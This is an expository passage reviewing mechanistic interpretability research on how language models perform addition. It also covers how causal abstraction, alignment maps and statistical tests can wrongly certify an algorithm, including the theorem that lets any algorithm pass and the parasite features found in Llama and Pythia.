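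Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different-sounding conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models were between 77% and 98% accurate. They found that the models represent a number a by a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

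The waves with T = 10 repeat every ten numbers, so they track the last digit. Those with T = 2 distinguish odd from even. Together with the straight line for a, the waves form a shape that the researchers call a helix.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with the ones the formula predicts for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21. Using the original number's real activations raised it by 8.34, and using a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the formula raised it by 6.13. Similar tests showed that activations at the end of the prompt come to follow the formula for a + b.

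Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that turns a and b into a + b. That step would distinguish the clock algorithm from the alternatives, because a model could also produce the waves for a + b with the pizza algorithm or by looking up memorized sums.

Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how "features", readable patterns in its activations, influence one another. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the company's 2025 report, describes features that work like entries in an addition table. One is active when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

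*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed interventions. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that the model arranges the months in a circle, but it does not answer by moving six steps around that circle.

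They used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds each quantity. Just before the hidden units of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% accuracy. Just after those units, they could swap the answer with about 100% accuracy. Then they copied activations between different kinds of question. For example, copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a months question made the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps at the best layer gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

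When activations were copied in the other direction, from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model returned the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. Months questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. A model that only moved around a circle of 12 months would have lost that difference.

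Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 hidden units in layer 18. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other units in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups that follow waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each unit multiplies the results of two sets of weights. On the calendar and clock questions, one set responds to the starting point and the other to the number to add in about 17 of the units. This begins to explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, although on ordinary sums both sets respond to both numbers.

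| Account | Strongest claim the evidence supports | What an algorithm claim would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Component claim: a small share of the hidden units, most with simple activation patterns, does much of the work in arithmetic. | A description of how the units work together. |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Variable claim: the models hold a, b and a + b largely as waves and use them to answer. | The step from a and b to a + b. |
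| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Component claim: certain features link pairs of last digits to the last digit of the answer. | An account of how such features produce whole answers. |
| Feucht and colleagues | Variable claim: Llama holds the total after layer 18 and uses it to choose a month, weekday or hour. | The conversion from the total to the answer, and the reason many swaps fail. |

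### Whether the four accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the wording. A hidden unit that is active when the answer is even can be described as following either a heuristic or a wave with a period of 2. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, while fast waves settle details such as whether it is odd or even. The two descriptions could then be compatible, with units that respond to a range of answers contributing to the estimate of size and units that respond to last digits contributing to the details.

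Two disagreements remain. In one, Nikankin and colleagues say that the models do not use a robust algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use the clock. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models cannot explain the disagreement. Neither group has established its claim. One way to decide would be to replace all the important hidden units with what they compute according to each account, and see which replacement better predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, so the test would cover many mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done part of this test. When they substituted formulas for the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important units, they kept about 75% of the performance that those units give with their real inputs.

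The other disagreement is over whether the models look up an answer or calculate it from waves. The sums 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both end in 5. An addition table has a separate entry for each, but a unit whose activation rises and falls in a wave as the total increases responds the same way to both. Claude and Llama may differ here, since no one has shown that they add in the same way.

The base-10 account has an advantage under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria because the same small set of units helps to explain four tasks. The account also shows how loose wording can mislead. "Llama represents months as a circle" is true of some of Llama's activations, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Llama adds months by moving around the circle.

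### Whether a checklist can settle anything

One objection is that authors can complete a checklist without learning anything more about a network. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate. They reply that reviewers should judge whether the stated assumptions are substantive and whether the authors have said what would count against those assumptions. They also exempt authors who describe their results without causal language. Such wording would make some papers more accurate but leave the causal question unanswered.

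Grading schemes have a similar weakness. *Verdicts*, an unsigned web guide, sorts claims about mechanisms into five levels, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". It places the indirect object circuit, as originally tested, on the second level. Its example for the top level is the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, because the Fourier algorithm supposedly explains every weight matrix. But the clock and pizza accounts differ on the central step of that explanation, so a claim can evidently reach the top of a demanding scale before researchers settle such a dispute.

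Lamsiyah and colleagues do better by grading each claim according to the alternatives that the evidence excludes. For a claim about a feature's role in a mechanism, they count a change in behavior without proper controls as weak evidence, and a predicted effect from a targeted intervention as moderate. Stronger evidence requires further controls and tests of other routes through the network. Authors can meet that standard only by running the experiments, not by describing their assumptions more fully.

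Disclosing which steps are missing can still help researchers choose the next experiment. Kantamneni and Tegmark said which step they had not found, and Feucht and colleagues cite their work among studies that leave open how networks compute with such waves. The evidence about the 28 units came from new interventions, and no disclosure rule could have replaced them.

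## Whether one network can pass for many algorithms

A test supports a claim only if it would have rejected the claim's rivals. If the P and Q algorithms both pass the same swap test on the same network, the result cannot support a uniqueness claim. It can still support an algorithm claim if only algorithms similar to P pass, since the test has then ruled out many others, but not if every algorithm for the task passes.

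Researchers have found cases where one network passes for many algorithms and cases where it doesn't, depending on how freely they translate the network's states into an algorithm's variables. They disagree about whether passing for many algorithms reveals a fault in the tests or is just a sign that one system can fit several descriptions.

### Rocks that compute

On an early account of computation, a physical system implements an algorithm if we can map its states to the algorithm's states so that both go through them in the same order. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that almost any system would then implement any computation. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. We can map 20 degrees to the inputs (1, 2, 3), 21 degrees to P = 3 with z = 3 still to add, and 22 degrees to the output 6. The rock then passes through the states of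 the P algorithm in the right order. With a different mapping, it follows the Q algorithm instead, or a few steps of a chess program.

David Chalmers replied that implementation needs causal structure. On this view, which Geiger and colleagues develop further, the system must have a separate part for each component of the computation's state, such as P and z. The parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. For example, if P had been 9, the output would have been 12, and the rock has no part that we could change to get that result.

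Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise enough to test on a network. The rock fails immediately, and so do many hypotheses about networks. The remaining question is how many algorithms pass the test on the same network.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

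One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that each unit in the circuit could be computing. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A unit can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. Either interpretation is possible as long as we can find gates for the later units that are consistent with it.

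The other strategy starts from the algorithm. XOR can be written as 56 different formulas that use AND, OR and negation and fit within the network's depth. One is "x or y, but not both x and y", and another is "x and not y, or y and not x". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 distinct mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

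As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

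These counts overstate the disagreement about algorithms. Some of the explanations place the same algorithm in different units, and many of the circuits may differ only in a redundant connection. XOR has just four distinct inputs (apart from added noise), so a perfect score is easy to achieve. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They also note that full causal abstraction is stricter than the accuracy score because it requires an explanation to account for every state of the network.

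Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores in a single network, which is enough to show that a perfect score doesn't establish uniqueness.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but identical functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that reasonable changes to the analysis produced different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports testing every subset of certain groups of hidden units in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. So some alternative circuits in language models implement the same mechanism, while others may implement different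 ones.

### A theorem that lets every algorithm pass

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Its main theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
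- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- For each layer and each possible output, some state of the layer makes the rest of the network produce that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

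If these hold, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. **Give every state a serial number.** Only countably many states can arise, but there are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore recode the layer so that each new coordinate has a different value for every state. Any one coordinate then identifies the input.
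2. **Assign a coordinate to each variable.** Since the coordinate identifies the input, we can look up the variable's value on that input, whatever the variable is.
3. **Deal with swaps.** Copying a coordinate from the source run into the base run usually creates a combination of serial numbers that no ordinary run produces. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and we are free to choose which. The combination identifies both the base and the source, so we can work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give it. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them for every combination to have its own.
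4. **Move on to the next layer.** Because each combination has its own activations, later layers still contain a record of what we swapped.

Suppose our adding network follows the P algorithm, but someone claims that it follows Q. For the earlier swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3), Q predicts 13. After the swap, one coordinate contains the serial number of (4, 5, 7) and another contains that of (1, 2, 3). The map turns this pair into activations close to those for, say, (4, 4, 5), and the network returns 13. The swap succeeds only because we calculated the answer when we built the map, as with the rock and its table of temperatures. An algorithm that starts by computing x − y would pass in the same way.

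The theorem shows only that suitable maps exist, so the researchers also tried to learn them, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They first repeated the equality experiment, in which accuracy with rotations had fallen sharply by the third layer. With the more flexible maps, accuracy for the two equality hypotheses was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

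The next experiment used the indirect object task and the Pythia language models. The algorithm being tested has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In untrained models, whose weights were random, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

This result goes beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. When nothing is swapped, the model gives the wrong names, so both the function claim and the algorithm claim are false. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect score with such a flexible map is not evidence for the algorithm. Checking the model's ordinary accuracy would reveal the problem in an untrained model, but not in a trained model that solves the task by other steps.

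Rotations did better on this test. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible maps scored almost perfectly before, during and after this point. The score with rotations, which are linear maps, roughly followed the model's performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. The researchers find this suggestive, but admit that they cannot use it to formally justify preferring linear maps.

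### The gender neuron

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones therefore looks like a natural remedy. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also make a false algorithm pass. (Denis Sutter led the work on the theorem as well.)

They begin by imagining a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with one hidden unit added. The unit is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. They then consider an absurd algorithm that puts a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

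We can describe the relevant part of the layer with two numbers. Let g be the activation of the new unit, and let n be the position along the direction that controls the verb. The verb is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Suppose "man" gives g = −1 and n = −0.5, while "woman" gives g = 1 and n = −0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, proportional to g + n and n − g.

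| | g + n | n − g | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Singular |
| "Woman" | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Singular |
| "Man", with g + n copied from "woman" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Plural |

The swap has the effect that the absurd algorithm predicts, even though gender doesn't influence the verb in this model. The rotation has mixed the two numbers, so part of the gender difference ends up in n.

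Sutter and colleagues call a false variable of this kind a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the alignment map connects the two. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along the separating direction, even if the two directions are at right angles. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

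They then looked for parasite features in real models, without adding any units. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each rotated the whole layer and then applied another linear transformation to two coordinates.

The first experiment tested the absurd agreement rule on Pythia-1B, using only singular subjects. Swapping the supposed gender variable made the predicted verb form more likely, though rotations alone had a weaker effect. To examine the map, the researchers moved prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates. The prompts separated by gender along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the other. When they repeated this for the real rule, number agreement, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce the right verbs.

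Nobody would propose the absurd rule, and the model's ordinary output contradicts it. The second experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible and gives the right answers. The algorithm adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the last digits and carrying a one if the total is more than 9. A published benchmark includes this carry as a variable that language models may use.

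Llama-3.1-8B answers these sums almost perfectly, but earlier researchers could not find the carry with rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, swapping the carry appeared to work. For example, copying the supposed carry from 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, into 27 + 64 = 91, which needs one, should change the answer to 81. But when Sutter and colleagues examined the plane, they saw the same pattern as in the gender experiment. They then ablated the two dimensions that the map had found.

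| Dimensions ablated | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The model hardly needs these dimensions to add, which is good evidence against the carry hypothesis at this location. It isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation. They also found that the same information about carrying could change the answer by amounts other than 10, which seems more telling. No correct method of addition works that way, so the size of the change must come from the map. Llama may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a form that linear maps cannot isolate.

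### The earlier dispute over swaps

A narrower version of this problem, the swap that works through a normally dormant pathway, had already caused an argument. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found an example on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They learned a direction v among the hidden units of one layer, such that swapping activations along v changed the model's answer. They then split it into two parts:

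v = v_null + v_row

v_null has no effect on the layer's output, but it distinguished the two orders of names much better than v_row, which causes the change in the answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two of the original measurements. The swap along v reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Swapping the layer's entire activation, which includes everything along v, raised it by 8%. If the layer normally passed this information to the output, the complete swap should also have had a large effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore called the effect of swapping along v an illusion.

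Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a network's real variables need not be at right angles to the directions that later weights ignore. A real variable may therefore have a part that later weights ignore, so finding such a part does not prove that the variable is an illusion. They also argue that an explanation based on such swaps can still predict the model's behavior and help people control it. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the published version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

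Both sides have a point, because one asks how the model normally works and the other asks how people can control it. Comparing a swap's effect with that of swapping the whole layer helps check whether the model normally uses a variable, but it cannot settle every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as real also had a larger effect than a swap of the complete state.

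The parasite argument also applies to directions that later weights use. A model may well use gender to choose between "he" and "she", for example, and the error is to connect that information with the form of the verb. We recognize this error because we know English grammar, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar computation may have no such knowledge to rely on. Sutter and colleagues concede that it is hard to say in general what makes two directions independent inside a network.

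### Whether a true claim can explain nothing

Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. They say a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map connects the two, because an experimenter can use the map to produce every effect the algorithm predicts. But an implementation claim can be true in this sense and explain very little.

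They illustrate this with the equality task. The usual algorithm has two inner variables, B₁ for whether the first pair is equal and B₂ for whether the second pair is. A different circuit could compute only D₁, whether the first pair is equal, and D₂, the final answer calculated directly from all four inputs. We can still recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ match. With this translation, the circuit implements the usual algorithm. But to set B₁ by hand, we have to fix D₁ and also replace the rule that computes D₂. Most people would say the circuit doesn't really follow the algorithm.

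Geiger and colleagues suggest that this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child learns the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also be able to do a version with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on an elaborate map gives us no reason to expect this.

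They also say that even the reversible networks could not learn the maps that exist according to the theorem. This was true for one equality-task algorithm, whose only inner variable is the first object and which scored about 50% with every kind of map. The networks did learn the maps for the two equality hypotheses and for the algorithm for the order of names.

This reply keeps the definition of implementation clear but leaves out much of what people usually mean by the word. A researcher who says that a network adds x and y first means more than that some map would make this description work. Under the minimal definition, claiming that a network that solves its task implements a particular algorithm would be almost uninformative. To make the claim informative, researchers have to restrict the map or require something besides successful swaps.

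### Three ways to restrict the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only certain kinds of map. Swapping whole hidden units is the strictest version, and it can distinguish networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 perfectly accurate recurrent networks that track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even. The researchers tested every set of hidden units in each network. The smallest set that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. But swapping only whole units is too strict for the many networks that spread a variable over shared units, and even rotations can admit parasites.

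In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study which changes of coordinates are safe when a representation is already divided into blocks, with one concept for each block. They prove that recoding the inside of a block, or moving its coordinates to new positions, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, and that any other change breaks at least one of them.

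Their example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. If we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and keep y₂ = x₂, then setting x₁ to 0 means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value. An intervention on one variable has become an operation involving two. The translation from D₁ and D₂ to B₁ and B₂ mixes variables in the same way, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. The result is less helpful at the start of an investigation, because researchers must find the right blocks before they can apply it.

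Another approach is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares this with an older debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Researchers responded by measuring how much a probe could memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the description needed to specify it. All of these methods would penalize a map that stores the algorithm's answers in a long table. But researchers never agreed on how heavily to penalize a probe's complexity, and the choice of penalty can determine which algorithm scores best.

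The third proposal is to require that the map generalize to new inputs. In one experiment on the indirect object task, researchers trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. A map that captures how the model represents the order of names should work for any names, so this test seems to detect a map that has only memorized its training examples.

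Parasite features are harder to catch this way. Sutter and colleagues' swaps still worked on sentences and sums that they had not used to fit the maps. Gender still separates new sentences, and the direction that steers the verb stays the same. A test with new examples of the same kind can therefore detect memorization but miss a false connection between two real directions.

### Whether several descriptions can be true at once

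Having several explanations of a network is sometimes harmless, since a coarse description and a detailed one can both be true. Two descriptions at the same level of detail can also be equally valid. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that people who only want to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

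Simplicity doesn't always break such ties. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two minimal explanations, where a symmetry of the network turns each into the other. The network that adds x, y and z all at once is similar. Swapping x and z turns the P algorithm into the Q algorithm and leaves the network's sum unchanged, so any preference that treats the inputs alike must rank P and Q equally.

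"It adds all three numbers at once" describes this network's steps better than either P or Q, because the network has no stage at which it has added only two of the numbers. Someone who accepts both P and Q and gives up the uniqueness claim therefore misses a better description.

Coexistence cannot justify saying that the untrained language models implement the algorithm, because the algorithm gets their answers wrong at every level of description. It also cannot justify attributing to a network an algorithm in which a carry changes the answer by some amount other than 10. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even someone who believes each network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

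### Tests that could settle the matter

The most direct way to judge a method is to try it on networks whose algorithms we know, such as the transformers that Sun and Toneva produced from six programs. A researcher could test the true program and several false ones on each network and count how often the method accepts a false one. Trained networks are messier than ones made from programs, so the error rate on them might be higher. Following the thought experiment about gender, researchers could also add a unit with no outgoing connections to an ordinary language model. They would then know that any variable that depends on that unit is false, however messy the rest of the model is.

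As another control, researchers can fit the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to a copy of the network with random weights. If the maps score 100% on both networks, as the most flexible maps did on the indirect object task, the result is not evidence of what training produced. Linear maps passed this control in the largest Pythia model tested. But the control would probably miss many parasite features, because they rely on directions that steer a trained model's output, and a random network may have no such directions.

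Researchers can expose those cases by testing rival algorithms, provided they choose the rivals before seeing the results and work equally hard to make each one pass. The rivals should include some that nobody believes the network uses. Before searching for a carry in Llama, for example, researchers could list algorithms in which carrying changes the answer by 7 or by 20. If these score nearly as well as the real carry with the same kind of map, the real carry's high score is not evidence that the model uses it. The case for the real carry is much stronger if it passes and the others clearly fail, although that result rules out only the rivals on the list.

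## How many inputs and interventions are enough

Comparing rival algorithms works only if the test includes inputs on which they differ. Researchers can rarely try every input and intervention, so most reported scores are estimates from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the usual practice as sampling a few thousand inputs and interventions and reporting a single number. Critics want a stated error rate, or an exhaustive test where the network is small enough. Researchers also don't agree on what the number should measure. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

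The failure rate is easiest to bound when no test fails. If a network departs from the claimed algorithm on a share p of inputs, the chance of finding no failures in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 successes in a row, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

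The network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10 has a million pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. Even if a thousand random swaps all succeed, about 3,000 pairs could still fail. Those failures may also follow a pattern. If the network goes wrong only when all three numbers are 10, a random sample of 300 inputs will miss the problem 74% of the time.

The 3/n limit applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled. A million successes with numbers up to 10 would put no limit on the failure rate for 11. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models agreed with the original on familiar patterns but not on new ones. Testing more familiar patterns would have measured that agreement more precisely without revealing the disagreement on new ones.

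An average can also hide severe failures within the sample. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the inputs on which published circuits do worst. On one prompt for the docstring circuit, the full model correctly predicted "names" as the next variable. The circuit's top prediction was "image", which appeared only in the prompt that supplied the replacement activations. Even a worst case can be mild, however. On one of the worst prompts for the greater-than circuit, the circuit and the model had the same top prediction.

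### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise will produce about 50 false positives.

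*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through a copy of the model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

A sentiment probe can succeed on a random network by more than luck, because the network still passes along information about the words it receives and the probe can learn that some words are more common in bad reviews. Its success doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

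The researchers propose comparing the trained network with many random ones:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Randomize the network's weights, apply the same method again, and record the new score. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the 5% level. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

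They applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. For the locations of places, they used a small Pythia model and randomized only the later layers, keeping the vectors that represent its input tokens. Those vectors already contained geographic information, but by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than its random versions.

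The sentiment result shows that beating random guesses was weak evidence, though it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since the gap grew in later layers. Passing the comparison with a random network isn't strong evidence either, because a trained network can differ from a random one without following the algorithm the researcher has in mind. The researchers call this test "a very low bar".

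One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error, but the researcher would also report every other explanation that the data cannot rule out. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, similarly warn that relying on one unstable estimate can make people unjustifiably confident that a model is safe.

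More data helps rule out explanations only if the tests can distinguish between them. In the network that adds x, y and z all at once, the P and Q algorithms both pass every swap of their own variables, so no number of additional swaps of the same kind would rule out either one.

### Error bounds that allow for repeated checking

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 500 prompts, finds a score just below 90%, and keeps adding prompts until the score passes 90%. Ordinary error bounds aren't valid here, because each check gives the researcher another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee's method gives bounds that stay valid however often the researcher checks.

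It starts with a definition of the target. The researcher states the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each trial. The target is the average score over both distributions. If the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average is within

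√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the target, where log is the natural logarithm. For 2,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is 3 percentage points.

One can check the result after every trial by dividing the 5% chance of error, δ, among all possible checks. Asiaee gives check number n a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ over infinitely many checks. The margin after 2,000 trials is then 7 points.

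A second method gives much narrower margins when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. A trial with score s multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(s − m), where the gambler chooses λ using only earlier trials. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. We can therefore rule out any m whose gambler has reached $20.

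For example, suppose every swap succeeds and we want to rule out a success rate of 90%. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, λ = 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.05, and it passes $20 after 62 successes. A researcher who fixed the sample size in advance would need only 29, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of swaps needed.

The method also lets a researcher choose the next intervention based on the last result, such as by focusing on swaps that resemble earlier failures. A plain average would then give too much weight to failures. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result by the swap's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used. If a type of swap makes up 1% of the original distribution but 20% of the tests, each result of that type gets a weight of one-twentieth. Some tests must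 always come from the original distribution, which keeps any single weight from becoming too large.

In a small experiment with five runs of each method, certification took more trials when interventions were chosen adaptively than when they were sampled at random. To certify that a simplified image classifier matched the original at least 90% of the time, the adaptive method, which learned from earlier failures, needed a median of 3,800 trials, while random sampling needed 1,217. To show that another simplified network had a match rate below 70%, the adaptive method needed 118 trials and random sampling needed 88.

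The choice of interventions mattered far more than sampling error. One simplified classifier kept 256 of the 512 hidden units in a layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the classifier matched the original on 99% of trials, and Asiaee could certify a match rate of at least 90% after 64 trials. When the chance was 50%, the classifier matched the original on only 69% of trials.

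A valid margin of error is easy to calculate, and without one a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two circuits is only sampling error. Researchers can reasonably defend leaving it out when they fix the test in advance and run a few thousand trials, because sampling error is then often smaller than the effect of changing the intervention.

Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring the activations of three name mover heads in an altered prompt recovered an average of 96.4% of the original behavior, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The betting method certified a recovery of at least 95% for both circuits, after 840 trials with three heads and 357 with 13. We therefore can't infer from a certified high score how many heads the full mechanism uses.

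### The minimum cost of a claim

Asiaee's method measures a score that has already been chosen. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, by He, Wu and colleagues, addresses which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many trials those claims require.

The rivals to a claim about a network are the mechanisms that would make it false. If the claim is true, a trial gives evidence against a rival when its result is more probable under the true mechanism than under the rival. We can measure this evidence by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Its average over many trials is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

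An experimenter can divide the trials among several kinds of experiment. Let w be the share given to experiment a. The information distance is

D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σ wₐ KL(true mechanism ‖ rival, in experiment a) ].

D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, using the best mix of experiments. He and colleagues prove three results about D* under mild conditions. In these results, α is the highest acceptable chance of certifying a false claim.

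- If D* = 0, no valid method can certify the claim with probability greater than α, however many trials it uses.
- If D* is positive, any valid method that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.
- As α approaches zero, an experimenter can come arbitrarily close to this minimum in relative terms, even without knowing the mechanism in advance.

If swaps always succeed in the real network and fail 1% of the time in the nearest rival, each success provides about 0.01 units of evidence, so D* is about 0.01. With α = 0.05, the minimum is then log(20)/0.01, or about 300 trials, which matches the rule of three.

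When the information distance is zero, the experimenter needs different experiments. The P and Q algorithms give the same output on every input, so D* is zero for experiments that compare only outputs. He et al. give another example with two small networks of noisy units. In the first network, each of four units reads the other three, and in the second, the signal passes along a chain. Two steps after the input, the two networks' outputs have identical probabilities. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four trials.

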